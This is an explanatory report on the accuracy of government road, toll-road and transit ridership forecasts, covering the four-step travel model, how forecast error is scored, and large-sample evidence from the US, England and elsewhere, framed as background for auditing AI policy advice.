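# The Accuracy Record of Government Traffic and Ridership Forecasts, and What It Implies for Auditing AI Policy Advice

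## How travel forecasts are made, used and scored

Travel forecasts estimate how many people will use a road, railway or bus line, usually years before it opens. The estimates come from a travel model, a computer program that calculates how many trips people make, where they go, and which mode and route they use. Governments rely on these estimates when they choose between projects, decide how big to build and allocate money. After a project opens, analysts can count its users and compare the count with the forecast, which researchers call an ex-post evaluation. Transport has unusually many of these evaluations. The largest database of road forecasts covers 1,291 projects, and the US government has published four studies since 1990 comparing predicted and actual ridership on new transit lines.

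Few other kinds of model-based policy advice have a record this long, so the record is of some interest now that officials also take advice from AI. An AI adviser is an AI system whose forecast, ranking or recommendation reaches officials before they decide. Forecasts from travel models have reached officials at that stage for decades.

### From households to traffic

Nearly all metropolitan planning organisations, state transport departments and local planning agencies in the United States use a four-step travel model, according to *New Travel Demand Modeling for Our Evolving Mobility Landscape*, an article from the university research consortium NITC.

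Before the first step, planners divide the region into zones and treat conditions within each zone as uniform. A large metropolitan area typically has a few thousand zones, according to *Transportation Network Analysis* (2025), a graduate textbook by Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan. The zones often follow census tracts so that planners can use the census's demographic data. Planners learn how people travel from surveys in which a sample of residents, usually for a small payment, keeps a diary of every trip over several weeks.

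Trip generation then turns households and jobs into a number of trips. *The Propagation of Uncertainty Through Travel Demand Models* (Zhao and Kockelman, 2002) gives a simple version for a corner of the Dallas–Fort Worth region. The number of commuting trips that zone $i$ produces is its number of households times a rate, $T_i = \alpha H_i$, where $\alpha$ averages about 2.3. Jobs attract trips at rates that depend on the type of job and district.

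Trip distribution gives each trip a destination. The common formula is

$$T_{ij} = T_i \, \frac{A_j F(t_{ij})}{\sum_k A_k F(t_{ik})}$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the number of trips from zone $i$ to zone $j$, $A_j$ is the number of trips that zone $j$ attracts, $t_{ij}$ is the travel time or cost between the two, and $F$ is a function that falls as travel gets slower or dearer. Planners call this a gravity model, since large places pull and distance weakens the pull.

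Mode choice splits the trips between car, bus, train and so on. Travel time, cost, convenience and personal preference all count at this point, according to *Long-term forecasts of statewide travel demand patterns* (2024), a study of Indiana. The model combines such things into a score $V_m$ for each mode $m$ and converts the scores into shares:

$$P_m = \frac{e^{V_m}}{\sum_l e^{V_l}}$$

Zhao and Kockelman's version has only two options, driving alone and everything else. With their average values, and with time measured in minutes, "everything else" gets 37% of trips when it is as fast as driving and 30% when it is ten minutes slower.

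The last step, route choice or traffic assignment, puts the trips onto particular roads and lines. It needs a rule for how traffic slows a road down, and Zhao and Kockelman use a standard one:

$$t = t_f \left(1 + 0.84 \left(\frac{q}{q_{max}}\right)^{5.5}\right)$$

Here $t_f$ is the travel time on the empty road, $q$ the traffic and $q_{max}$ the capacity. Travel on a road at capacity takes 1.84 times as long as on an empty one, and 10% more traffic raises that to 2.42 times. On a road at 40% of capacity, the same percentage increase adds too little time for a driver to notice.

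Drivers' route choices and travel times depend on each other, because drivers avoid slow roads and roads slow down as more drivers use them. The model therefore repeats the calculation until no traveller could save time by switching route, a state modellers call user equilibrium. More sophisticated models repeat the earlier steps as well, since congestion also affects where people go and whether they drive.

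### Where the assumptions come in

The four steps need inputs that they cannot produce, such as the population of a city twenty years from now. According to *Capital Investment Grants Program* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a region-wide model needs figures for population, employment, household incomes, transit service and fares, and highway capacity, among other things. For a future year, each of these figures is itself a forecast.

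Phoenix's first light rail line, 19.7 miles long, opened in December 2008 and drew far more riders than forecast for its opening year. The line's operator attributed this largely to the forecast's population inputs, according to *East Valley Light Rail Project* (2013) from the Federal Transit Administration, which funds new transit lines in the US. The inputs did not include the rapid growth in student numbers at Arizona State University, and the forecast was 9,000 student trips a day too low. They also did not include a rise in households without cars during a construction boom that brought in low-paid temporary workers. This accounted for a shortfall of 3,800 trips. The two groups may overlap, so the shortfalls cannot simply be added together.

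Travel speed affects the forecasting steps that predict destination, mode and route. In Phoenix, planners assumed the trains would take 56 minutes end to end, but they take about 65. On its own, the slower speed should have reduced ridership below the forecast, yet ridership exceeded it. Judging a model by its total can therefore miss errors that offset each other.

Fuel prices affect traffic forecasts mostly through the cost of driving, but they can also affect them through the data forecasters use to calibrate their models. After the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, Danish traffic fell for the first time in decades, and forecasters adjusted their models as if the fall would last. Traffic boomed in the 1980s, and within about a decade the inaccuracy of Danish road forecasts rose from 3% to 55%. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2013), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*,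 attribute this to "assumption drag", the habit of keeping an assumption after the data have contradicted it.

### How an error travels

Each step uses the previous step's output as its input. Suppose the ridership of a new line is the product of five numbers: households, trips per household, the share of trips going downtown, the share of those made by public transport, and the share of those on this particular line. If each number is 10% too high, none looks badly wrong, but the forecast is 61% too high. In *Scaling the Summit* (2019), an article that draws on interviews with transit professionals, Voulgaris notes that even small differences in assumptions, or a typing error, can grow this way. She adds that the person who runs the model is sometimes not the person who built it, and may treat it as a black box.

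Errors can also cancel. Zhao and Kockelman tested whether they mostly accumulate or cancel. They took a network of 25 zones and 818 road links, gave every input and parameter a standard deviation of 30% of its average value, and ran the four steps 100 times with random draws. Average uncertainty, relative to the size of each quantity, grew through trip generation, distribution and mode choice. It shrank somewhat at route choice, but generally not below the initial 30%. On two links they examined closely, it was 31% and 32%.

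The shrinkage occurs because traffic on a road is the sum of flows between many pairs of zones, and some of the errors in a sum offset each other. Total miles driven on the whole network varied even less, by 24%. The standard deviation of travel time was 1.9 times the average on the congested link and 0.13 times the average on the uncongested link. This model did not feed travel times back into the choice of destination and mode. In a model that did, the errors could grow again.

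The 30% was an assumption, as was the degree to which errors in different inputs moved together, and only about 6% of the links were congested. The experiment is therefore decent evidence of how uncertainty moves through the steps, but poor evidence of the size of the error in any actual forecast. It does support the Phoenix story in one respect, because the inputs that most affected the result were the trip rates and job totals, which enter at the very beginning.

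Errors can also arise late in the forecasting process. Portland, Oregon, opened a 3.3-mile streetcar extension across the Willamette River in September 2012. The regional travel model had predicted 8,100 trips on an average weekday in the opening year, but a 2015 count found 2,500. The Federal Transit Administration's *Streetcar Loop Project* (2016) breaks down the difference by type of trip. The model was close for trips wholly within the central city, predicting 1,950 when the actual number was 1,700. But it predicted 5,900 trips by riders who combine the streetcar with a regional bus or train, and the survey found 700. That gap of 5,200 accounts for nearly all of the error.

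The error apparently came mainly from the part of the model that chooses paths through the transit network. Someone who arrives downtown by train can walk the last stretch or change to the streetcar, and the model overstated the appeal of changing. Less frequent service explains some of the rest, since the forecast assumed a streetcar every 12 minutes and riders got one every 15. Even perfect forecasts of population and jobs would have corrected little of the error.

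### Who orders a forecast, and what depends on it

A project's sponsor, the agency or company proposing it, usually commissions the forecast. In the main US federal programme for new transit lines, sponsors predict cost and ridership, and the Federal Transit Administration uses those predictions to rate projects. A project needs a rating of at least "medium" on a five-point scale to be eligible for money. According to GAO, sponsors may choose among three ways of predicting ridership: a region-wide travel model, a method that starts from surveys of existing riders and estimates how ridership would change, or the Federal Transit Administration's own software, STOPS.

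Officials use a project's forecast at several stages, and the number can change between them. The Federal Transit Administration's *Predicted Versus Actual Impacts of Capital Investment Grants Projects* (2020) lists three stages in the federal process for projects that opened between 2007 and 2015: entry into preliminary engineering, entry into final design and the signing of the grant agreement. Before these stages, local officials had already used an early forecast to choose a route and a type of vehicle.

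Planners also use forecasts to decide how large to build a project. Bangkok's Skytrain, a US$2 billion elevated railway, had a passenger forecast 2.5 times its actual traffic. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that its platforms are too long for the trains that now run and that spare carriages are parked in the depot. They also cite British roads that were built too small because the forecasts were too low. Widening a busy road costs much more than building it wide in the first place.

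### Scoring one forecast, and many

The common measure is the percent difference from forecast. With $A$ for actual use and $F$ for forecast use,

$$D = \frac{A - F}{F} \times 100$$

A negative value means that fewer people came than the forecast promised. Bangkok scores −60.

The choice of denominator matters more than one might think. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that passenger traffic on 25 rail projects was on average 51.4% below forecast. They also report that the forecasts were on average 105.6% too high. These are the same fact. If a forecast is 100 and the actual figure is 48.6, traffic is 51.4% below the forecast. But the forecast exceeds the traffic by 51.4, and 51.4 divided by 48.6 is about 106%. In general an overestimate, as a percentage of actual use, is

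$$\frac{F - A}{A} \times 100 = \frac{-D}{100 + D} \times 100$$

"Too high by 106%" and "51% short" can describe the same forecasting error, but the first sounds twice as bad. A reader who sees the two figures in different places may well think they come from different studies.

The 105.6% matches the result of converting the average shortfall to an overestimate, and the limits of the published confidence interval convert in the same way. Averaging each project's overestimate would generally give a larger figure. If one line gets 20% of its forecast riders and another gets 80%, the average shortfall is 50%, which converts to an overestimate of 100%. The separate overestimates are 400% and 25%, which average about 212%.

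For a sample of $n$ projects, analysts mostly want to know three things. The mean of the signed differences is the bias:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i$$

In this technical sense, bias implies nothing about anyone's motives. It is simply what remains when positive and negative errors have offset each other. The typical size of an error, whichever way it goes, is the mean absolute difference:

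$$\text{mean absolute difference} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |D_i|$$

And the spread, how widely single forecasts scatter, is commonly the distance between two percentiles:

$$\text{spread} = D_{95} - D_{5}$$

Five percent of projects score below $D_5$ and five percent above $D_{95}$, so 90 percent lie between them. Some analysts report half the distance between these two percentiles, roughly as a plus-or-minus figure. A single extreme project barely changes the percentiles. The mean is more sensitive to extreme projects because $D$ can never fall below −100 but has no upper limit.

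A sample can have almost no bias and still consist of bad forecasts. If one road carries 40% more traffic than forecast and another 40% less, the bias is zero but the mean absolute difference is 40%. Such errors might be acceptable to a ministry that builds hundreds of roads, but less so to a town served by one of them.

The measured accuracy also depends on whether projects count equally or in proportion to their size. In the 2020 federal study, the average project reached 92% of its forecast, but total ridership was only 83% of the total forecast because some of the largest projects fell well short.

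### Choices that change the score

$A$ and $F$ each have several candidate values, and the evaluator's choice among them can turn a success into a failure. The table shows Phoenix and Portland scored in different ways, all arithmetically correct.

| Line | Count | Forecast | Percent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix light rail | 34,800 (first-year average) | 26,000 for the opening year, at the grant agreement | +34 |
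| Phoenix light rail | 40,700 (2011) | 26,000 for the opening year, at the grant agreement | +57 |
| Phoenix light rail | 40,700 (2011) | 49,900 for 2020, at the grant agreement | −18 |
| Phoenix light rail | 40,700 (2011) | 25,800 for 2020, at entry into preliminary engineering | +58 |
| Portland streetcar | 2,500 (2015) | 8,100 for the opening year, at entry into the programme | −69 |
| Portland streetcar | 2,500 (2015) | 3,900 for the opening year, at the grant agreement | −36 |

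Two lines are too few to support conclusions about forecasting in general, but they show how easily a summary can change sign depending on which figures are used. The bias is about +10 using 26,000 for Phoenix and 3,900 for Portland, but about −44 using 49,900 and 8,100.

Portland's planners made two forecasts for the new route, so anyone checking their accuracy has to decide which one to score. The first was 8,100 trips a day. After a survey of riders on the city's existing streetcar line cast doubt on that figure, the planners tried a different method. They calculated how many trips the existing line attracted per nearby household and per nearby job, then applied the same rates to the new route, which gave 3,900. This second forecast was still too high by 1,400 trips a day, compared with 5,600 for the first.

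Sponsors sometimes object to scoring early forecasts because forecasts improve as planning goes on. In *Measuring Inaccuracy in Travel Demand Forecasting* (2005), Flyvbjerg argues that if the purpose is to learn whether officials decided on good information, the forecast to score is the one they had when they decided to build, and later forecasts are irrelevant. This seems right, but a large project rarely has one moment of decision. The Federal Transit Administration scores the forecast at the grant agreement, because that forecast was the basis for its own commitment and reflected the final design. An audit of the federal grant for the Portland streetcar should therefore use the forecast of 3,900, while an audit of the decision to take the project into the federal programme, two and a half years earlier, should use the forecast of 8,100.

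An opening-year forecast covers the first year or so of service, while a horizon-year forecast covers a design year, usually about 20 years off. Opening-year forecasts are much easier to check. For its 2003 and 2007 studies, the Federal Transit Administration had only horizon-year forecasts, so its staff had to guess the eventual "actual" ridership by extrapolating trends. The 2020 study could compare opening-year forecasts with real counts.

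The agency admits, however, that the official ratings of these projects used only horizon-year forecasts, and that some sponsors prepared their opening-year forecasts carefully while others treated them as "after-thoughts". Under Flyvbjerg's test, the forecast to score is the one decision-makers relied on, which for Phoenix's rating was the horizon-year forecast of 49,900. The −18 in the table is not a fair score for that forecast, because it compares a 2011 count with a prediction for 2020. A 2020 count would not be much better, since transit ridership collapsed that year with the pandemic and the count would reflect that collapse more than the accuracy of the model.

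Evaluators also have to choose how long after opening to measure demand. People take time to discover a new line and change their habits, and a new service may have early problems. A manager at Eurotunnel, which runs the Channel Tunnel, complained to Flyvbjerg that judging a project on its first years was misleading. Some forecasts assume a gradual start, with perhaps half of full demand in the first year and 80% in the second. Comparing such a forecast with an opening-year count tests the assumed build-up as well as the model.

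Flyvbjerg accepts the point in principle but not for large samples. Few projects have both a forecast and a count for, say, the fifth year, so requiring both would leave almost nothing to study. He also doubts that later counts would prove many forecasts right. More than five years after opening, the Channel Tunnel's passenger trains carried 45% of the number forecast for the first year. The Humber Bridge in England had about half its forecast traffic after 16 years. Traffic can also be unusually high at first, as on the Øresund bridge between Denmark and Sweden, where sightseers helped push road traffic 19% higher in the first month than in the same month a year later.

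Those are individual cases, mostly of projects already known for disappointing. Better evidence comes from 55 US rail projects. *Ridership Ramp-Up?* (Shinn and Voulgaris, 2019) controlled for petrol prices, population, income and unemployment, and found significant increases in ridership in the first two years after opening, though results varied greatly between projects. The thesis behind that paper, Shinn's *Ridership Ramp-Up for Fixed-Guideway Transit Projects* (2018), puts the average rise from the opening year to the next at 6%. *Ridership trends of new start rail projects* likewise found that use of new US light rail systems matured fairly quickly and that later growth came from more lines and more service.

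The average build-up of 6% can explain a narrow miss but not a wide one. A line that opens 40% below its forecast and then gains 6% is still 36% below. Phoenix was well above the average, with ridership growing by 17% between the first year and 2011, during a recession and despite a cut in train frequency. The federal studies now generally use a survey taken about two years after opening, which seems a sensible compromise.

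Finally, the count itself can be wrong. If it is ten percent too low, a perfect forecast scores −10. Until 2012, the standard method on US transit was a paper questionnaire handed out on board. Passengers on short trips struggled to finish it before getting off, so long trips were overrepresented, and ten percent or more of the answers could be illogical. Interviewers with tablets and automatic passenger counters have since made the data more accurate. Results also depend on when the count is taken. Phoenix's trains are busier during the academic year and in winter, when temporary residents arrive, so a summer count would have made the forecast look better than it was. On roads, some agencies average traffic over the whole week and others over weekdays only.

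The definition of a user can matter more than any counting error. For the Portland streetcar, the Federal Transit Administration counted only trips that began or ended at one of the new stations east of the river, although the cars also crossed the bridge and ran along existing track downtown. Portland Streetcar's *Ridership Counts* covers that whole service, and its quarterly weekday averages ranged from about 2,800 to 4,100 over two years. Comparing the best quarter with the forecast of 3,900 would make the forecast look slightly too low, but the operator's figure includes trips that the agency excluded.

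## Large-sample comparisons of road traffic with its forecasts

A single road can miss its forecast for reasons specific to that road, so researchers compare many roads to judge how accurate forecasts are in general. The largest such comparison is the National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (NCHRP Report 934, 2020). It covers 1,291 projects from six US states, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. About 90% of the projects opened in 2003 or later. Hoque's *Accuracy and Uncertainty in Traffic and Transit Ridership Forecasts* (2022) analyzes the same data further.

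On average, traffic was 5.6% below forecast. The mean absolute difference was 17.3%, or about 3,500 vehicles a day. For 90% of projects, traffic was between 38% below forecast and 37% above it. Just over two thirds of the projects had less traffic than forecast.

The project team scored opening-year forecasts against the first count after opening. If that count came later than the forecast year, they scaled the forecast up to the year of the count, usually along a straight line between the opening-year and design-year forecasts. Many projects have several segments, each with its own forecast, such as the motorway, crossing road and ramps of an interchange. The team averaged each project's segments before scoring the project.

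When the team scored all 3,911 segments separately instead of averaging them by project, traffic was 0.65% above forecast on average, and the mean absolute difference rose to 24.7%. The absolute difference was larger because errors on different segments of a project partly cancel when averaged. The average probably changed from below forecast to above because scoring segments separately gives more weight to projects with many segments. One agency supplied 1,292 segments from only 99 projects, and traffic on its projects was 11.7% above forecast on average.

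### What is in the sample

| Group | Projects | Mean difference (%) | Mean absolute difference (%) | 90% of projects between (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 1,291 | −5.6 | 17.3 | −38 and +37 |
| Resurfacing | 618 | −9.2 | 14.5 | −37 and +14 |
| Added capacity on existing roads | 281 | +1.3 | 20.2 | −35 and +52 |
| New roads | 28 | −9.2 | 10.6 | −19 and +4 |
| "Agency E" | 562 | −9.5 | 13.7 | −36 and +12 |
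| All other agencies | 729 | −2.7 | 20.1 | −40 and +50 |
| Opened before 1990 | 77 | +8.4 | 28.9 | −47 and +89 |
| Opened 1991–2002 | 49 | +26.3 | 33.9 | −20 and +63 |
| Opened 2003–2007 | 168 | −2.3 | 16.5 | −34 and +41 |
| Opened 2008–2014 | 879 | −8.2 | 15.5 | −36 and +18 |
| Opened after 2014 | 118 | −13.4 | 17.0 | −45 and +12 |

Almost half of the projects are resurfacings, which add no lanes. Only 309 are known to have added capacity or built a new road, and the type of another 364 is unknown. The third row of the table is therefore more relevant than the first to a planner deciding whether to widen a road. Forecasts for added capacity had almost no bias, but they were less accurate than forecasts overall, and one project in twenty had at least 52% more traffic than forecast.

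One agency, which the report anonymizes as Agency E, supplied 44% of the projects. It has recorded nearly every forecast since the early 2000s, so its records are probably the least selective in the database. Many of its projects were routine, and many opened in the aftermath of the Great Recession of 2008–2009. Excluding Agency E halves the average shortfall to 2.7% and raises the mean absolute difference to 20.1%.

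Other agencies supplied whatever records they had kept, which for earlier decades were mostly those of major projects. The National Academies warn that the resulting set of 1,291 projects is not a random or representative sample. Nobody knows how closely its averages match those for road forecasts in general.

Another weakness is that the team could not confirm when work finished on 488 projects, or 38%. They assumed that routine jobs finished within a year of the planned opening and major construction within two years, then used the first traffic count after that. If a widening took longer, the "actual" traffic was counted on the old road or during construction. That count would miss any drivers the new lanes later attracted, making the forecast look too high.

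The team also checked by hand the 399 segments where the traffic count differed from the forecast by more than 75%. All but 18 of these differences appeared to be data errors. For example, a motorway ramp with a forecast of 10,780 vehicles a day had a count of 129,013, which looks like the figure for the motorway itself. This cleaning removed 200 segments and seems justified, but errors that produced smaller differences will have stayed in the data.

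### The recession, and the change of sign around 2003

Fewer people commute when unemployment is high, and 879 of the projects opened between 2008 and 2014. Hoque therefore estimated how accurate the forecasts would have been without the Great Recession. The calculation keeps each forecast unchanged and raises the traffic count by about 3% for every percentage point by which county unemployment exceeded its 2007 level. If unemployment in a county had risen from 5% to 10%, for example, the count would go up by about 15%.

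This adjustment moves the mean for the 2008–2014 projects from −8.2% to +1.9%, and the mean for the whole sample from −5.6% to +1.3%. The mean absolute difference stays at 17.3%, and the spread grows slightly. Hoque concludes that the recession was the major cause of the average shortfall, and that other factors caused the scatter.

The conclusion about the scatter is solid, but the one about the average is less certain. The 3% comes from a regression on the same database, so the adjustment is not an independent test. Forecasters also made 564 of these forecasts between 2008 and 2014, when many could already see the recession. The National Academies found that forecasts seem to assume the economy will stay as it is in the year of the forecast, so without a recession those forecasters would presumably have predicted more traffic. The calculation raises only the counts, so it probably overstates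 the effect of the recession. Finally, the adjustment does not apply to the 118 projects that opened after 2014, which have the largest average shortfall of any period in the table.

A simpler comparison does suggest that the economy mattered. Traffic was on average 7.9% below forecast where unemployment rose between the forecast and the count, and 1.3% below where unemployment fell or stayed level.

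Projects that opened before 2003 generally had more traffic than forecast, and later ones had less. This shift came several years before the recession began, so the recession cannot explain it. Hoque still found the shift after adjusting for the recession. Hoque also found it among projects that added capacity, so the growing share of resurfacings does not fully account for it.

Hoque's best guess is that forecasters missed a change in how much people drive. Distance driven per person in the US grew rapidly in the 1980s and 1990s as more households bought cars and more women took jobs outside the home. It levelled off in the 2000s, then declined, and began to recover around 2013. A five-year rolling average of the forecast errors roughly follows that curve. This is only a correlation between two trends, but it would fit the "assumption drag" of the Danish forecasts. If this is right, the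 sign of the average error depends more on the decade than on the forecasters' method, and is no reason to expect the next decade's forecasts to err in the same direction.

### Which forecasts were more accurate

Forecasts were more accurate for busier roads. The mean absolute difference was 24.6% for projects with a forecast of up to 3,000 vehicles a day, and 10.2% for those above 60,000. One reason is that an error of 500 vehicles is a large percentage of a small number. Another is that a travel model may put all the traffic from a zone onto the network at a single point, which hardly matters on a motorway but can badly distort the forecast for a side street. Errors are also more likely to cancel out on a road that collects traffic from many places.

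Forecasts for the busiest roads had a more consistent bias. Of the projects forecast to carry more than 60,000 vehicles a day, 90% had traffic between 24.5% below forecast and 3.7% above it. An official who reads such a forecast can expect a fairly small error, probably with traffic lower than forecast.

Forecasts were generally less accurate when more years separated them from the traffic count. The mean absolute difference between forecast and counted traffic was 14.4% at one year, 17.5% at three, 16.0% at four and 23.7% at five or more. At five or more years, traffic averaged 1.7% above forecast, so the longer interval increased the scatter without producing an average shortfall.

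More recent forecasts were more accurate. The mean absolute difference was 30.8% for forecasts from before 1980, 15.8% for those from 2001–2010 and 11.8% for those made after 2010. Better data and models may have helped, but the National Academies suggest that the task may also have become easier, because states now build fewer big projects and growth in car ownership has largely ended. The study's design also contributes, because a forecast from 2012 could enter the sample only if its road had opened by 2017, so the newest forecasts all look only a few years ahead.

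Among agencies with more than a handful of projects, the mean absolute difference ranged from 13.7% for Agency E to 31.9% for the agency with the 99 many-segment projects. It was 17.4% for consultants and 21.5% for state transport departments. These figures don't show who forecasts best, because the agencies contributed different kinds of projects from different decades.

The comparison of forecasting methods is the most relevant one for anyone who relies on models. Regional travel models had a mean absolute difference of 16.9% over 179 projects, compared with 22.2% over 252 projects for trend lines, which extend past traffic counts into the future. Another 177 forecasts came from "professional judgment", which usually meant that a forecaster blended a model's result with a trend line. Their mean absolute difference was 17.8%, so the blending apparently did not improve on the models alone.

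This comparison appears to favor models modestly, but the trend lines had almost no bias, with a mean of −0.1%, while the models' forecasts were too high, with a mean of −8.4%. The method is also unknown for 676 projects, more than half of the sample. Some of the labels are guesses, because the Minnesota reports often contained little information about the method, and the team assumed that forecasters had used trend lines because the reports were old. Old forecasts in this database are much less accurate than new ones, so part of the difference between the methods may be due to the age of the forecasts.

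However, forecasters can use a travel model on almost any project, while a trend line needs an existing road with a history of counts, so the models may have been used on harder cases. The National Academies' regression, which controls for some of these differences, also associates travel models with a narrower range of outcomes. The models are probably somewhat better than trend lines, but 5 percentage points is a poor estimate of the difference. The literature review in the National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* summarises a British study of 44 projects built between 1962 and 1971, which found no evidence that more sophisticated methods gave more accurate forecasts.

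### The half-lane test

Engineers have an old saying that a traffic forecast only needs to be accurate to within half a lane. This is sensible because forecasts are used to make decisions, and an error that leaves the decision unchanged does little harm. *Large-N Analysis*, the main statistical chapter of the National Academies' report, finds that 95% of the forecasts meet this standard.

The test works by calculating how many lanes the forecast traffic would need in each direction, doing the same for the counted traffic, and comparing the two. Leaving aside corrections for heavy vehicles and types of driver, the number of lanes is

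$$N = \frac{Q \, s \, d}{c \, p}$$

rounded up to a whole number. Here $Q$ is the daily traffic, $s$ the share of it that travels in the peak hour, $d$ the share of peak-hour traffic in the busier direction, $c$ the hourly capacity of a lane, and $p$ a factor that allows for uneven flow within the hour. Most records lacked these details, so the team used standard values. For an urban motorway these are $s = 0.097$, $d = 0.558$, $c = 2{,}400$ and $p = 0.92$.

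With these values, each pair of opposing lanes can carry about 40,800 vehicles a day. A motorway with a forecast of 60,000 needs two lanes each way, and the forecast passes if the count is between about 40,800 and 81,600, or from 32% below the forecast to 36% above it.

The test is even easier to pass on small roads. With the standard values for a rural two-lane road, one lane each way is enough for about 22,000 vehicles a day. A forecast of 5,000 would pass even if the count were four times as high, and it could not fail by being too high, because a road cannot have less than one lane. Rounding to whole lanes can also make a close forecast fail. A motorway forecast of 42,000 fails if the count is 40,000, although the error is under 5%.

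The team found that 37 segments, or 1%, would have needed another lane, and that 158, or 4%, could have had fewer. These are percentages of segments, although the report's conclusions refer to forecasts. All 195 failures were on roads of known class, mostly interstates and principal arterials, but the class of half the segments (1,958) is unknown. If the lane calculation used the same classes as the report's other results, the failure rate was about 10% for segments of known class and 25% for interstates (108 of 434).

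Resurfacing a road doesn't involve deciding how many lanes it should have. The 95% figure therefore supports the claim that most routine road forecasts are good enough for routine purposes. It provides little evidence about forecasts for widenings and new motorways, where planners do have to choose the number of lanes, and the figure for interstates suggests that those forecasts are considerably less accurate.

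Hoque also reports a stricter comparison, in which 46.5% of the forecasts differed from the traffic count by less than the error that engineering guidelines allow in the count itself. The counts for these projects are too imprecise to show that the forecasts were wrong.

### Other samples of free roads

Most earlier studies of roads without tolls found more traffic than forecast. Nicolaisen and Driscoll (2014), cited in the National Academies' literature review, combined 12 studies of road and rail forecasts and found that traffic on these roads was typically 3% to 11% above forecast. Flyvbjerg's 2005 sample of 183 roads falls within that range, at 9.5%.

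The earlier findings conflict less with the −5.6% than they seem to. The earlier studies mostly covered large projects from decades when driving was growing quickly, and traffic on the older projects in the new database was also above forecast on average. Some of the roads are also the same, because the database took its European projects from one of those studies. Traffic on those projects was 15.6% above forecast on average.

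Virginia is the exception among the earlier studies. Miller and colleagues (2016) examined 39 projects there and found that traffic fell well short of forecasts, with a median error of 31% according to Hoque. They divided the error by the actual traffic rather than the forecast. On the scale used for the other samples, a forecast 31% above the count is a difference of −24%, which is still far worse than the average in the larger database. On one Virginia project, the forecast errors left drivers with a level of service of E when the target was C.

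The project team had access to the Virginia data but left them out of the 1,291 projects, along with data from Kentucky, because converting the formats would have taken too much work. Adding 39 projects would hardly have changed the overall average, but the omission shows that the contents of such a database depend on whose records are easy to convert.

### England's evaluations

England's record is closer to complete. National Highways, formerly Highways England, runs the country's motorways and main roads and has evaluated its major schemes since 2002. National Highways (2026) confirms that the programme covers all of them, so the company cannot select only its successes for evaluation.

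Highways England's *Post Opening Project Evaluation of Major Schemes* (2019) summarises 85 schemes that opened between 2002 and 2014. For 59% of schemes, the forecast of traffic after opening was within 15% of the actual figure, the government's standard for accuracy. Forecasts were more often too high than too low, usually because expected traffic growth did not occur, often because planners had appraised the scheme before the 2008 downturn. Some of the error was already present before the schemes opened, since only 78% of forecasts of traffic before the scheme were within 15% of the actual figure.

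These evaluations also compare the schemes' benefits with their forecasts. Planners value a road scheme largely by the time it saves, which is roughly the saving per journey multiplied by the number of journeys. In the 21 to 29 schemes with detailed enough records, drivers saved about three minutes in peak hours, as predicted. But the total value of time savings was about £23 billion, against a forecast of £32.7 billion. Highways England attributes the gap of about 30% mainly to lower traffic growth. The £23 billion is itself partly a forecast, because it covers the whole life of the schemes and the evaluators had at most five years of data. Even so, a traffic error too small to change the number of lanes a road needs can remove a large part of the case for building them.

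Newer evaluations also found shortfalls. In February 2026 the government published 16 reports on smart motorways, which use technology such as variable speed limits to manage traffic. According to the *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance* (2026) by ORR, the company's regulator, 11 of the reports assessed schemes five years after opening. Eight of those 11 schemes were not on track to deliver the value for money planners had expected, and six were falling short on time savings. ORR sees the same tendency in eight recent five-year evaluations of other road schemes. These results concern benefits rather than traffic counts, so they cannot be added to the samples above.

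National Highways' *Post Opening Project Evaluation (POPE) factsheet* lists lower-than-forecast traffic as a common finding. It attributes this to events such as recessions and the pandemic, and to "overly optimistic" forecasts. Many of the projects now under evaluation relied on national growth forecasts that the government replaced in 2022. The factsheet adds that evaluators sometimes cannot compare forecast and actual traffic because the original forecasting report is missing.

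There is less evidence on schemes run by local councils. The Department for Transport's *Local Authority Major Schemes Meta-evaluation report 2025* (2026) covers 36 road, tram, bus and mixed schemes, but only 10 of them reported on value for money after opening. The median ratio of benefits to costs for those 10 fell from 6.4 in the forecast to 5.2, mainly because the business cases had overestimated the benefits. The pandemic affected many of these results.

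### Toll roads

The 1,291-project database contains only seven segments known to have tolls, so it is almost no help in judging toll-road forecasts. Investors and rating agencies have studied toll roads more closely, because a road with less traffic than forecast may not earn enough to repay its debt. The National Academies and Hoque bring together several toll-road samples.

| Sample | Toll roads | Result |
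|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 104 | Traffic 23% below forecast |
| Australia | 14 | Traffic 45% below forecast in the first year |
| United States | 15 | Traffic 35% below forecast |
| United States | 26 | Opening-year revenue 41% below forecast |
| Norway | 68 | Traffic 4% above forecast |

The revenue figure is not directly comparable with the others because revenue also depends on the toll and the share of lorries. Even so, the shortfalls outside Norway are several times larger than the average error on free roads in any period since 2003, except for the projects that opened after 2014. In 2004, the rating agency Standard & Poor's compared its sample with free roads from Flyvbjerg's database and found that toll forecasts were 20 to 30 percentage points more optimistic.

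In the worldwide sample, the ratio of actual to forecast traffic roughly followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.26. Under that distribution, fewer than one toll road in five reaches its forecast.

A slow start explains only part of the shortfall. On Spanish toll roads, traffic was 35% below forecast in the first year, 31% in the second and 27% in the third. On the Australian roads, the gap narrowed by only about 2.5 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would take about 18 years to close. Standard & Poor's also found that forecasts remained too optimistic through the first five years of operation. Its analysts thought their sample contained too many financially strong projects, so forecasts for toll roads in general were probably even further off.

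## Large-sample comparisons of rail and bus ridership with its forecasts

Rail forecasts have mostly predicted too many passengers. Forecasts for toll-free roads have erred in both directions, and their average error has been fairly small.

The best-known evidence is a study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, first published in 2005. It covers 210 projects in 14 countries, completed between 1969 and 1998 at a total cost of about US$59 billion. Only 27 are railways, including urban, conventional and high-speed lines. For each project, the researchers compared first-year traffic with the forecast for that year that officials had when they decided to build. Where that forecast was missing, they used the closest one available, which was usually made later.

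The average rail shortfall of 51.4% comes from 25 of the 27 railways. More than nine in ten of these carried fewer passengers than forecast. Eighteen fell short by more than 40%, and none beat its forecast by more than 20%. Half the roads had traffic more than 20% above or below forecast, but the road forecasts were too low about as often as too high. The researchers argue that ordinary uncertainty could produce this balance but not the rail pattern, because it should cause errors in both directions about equally often.

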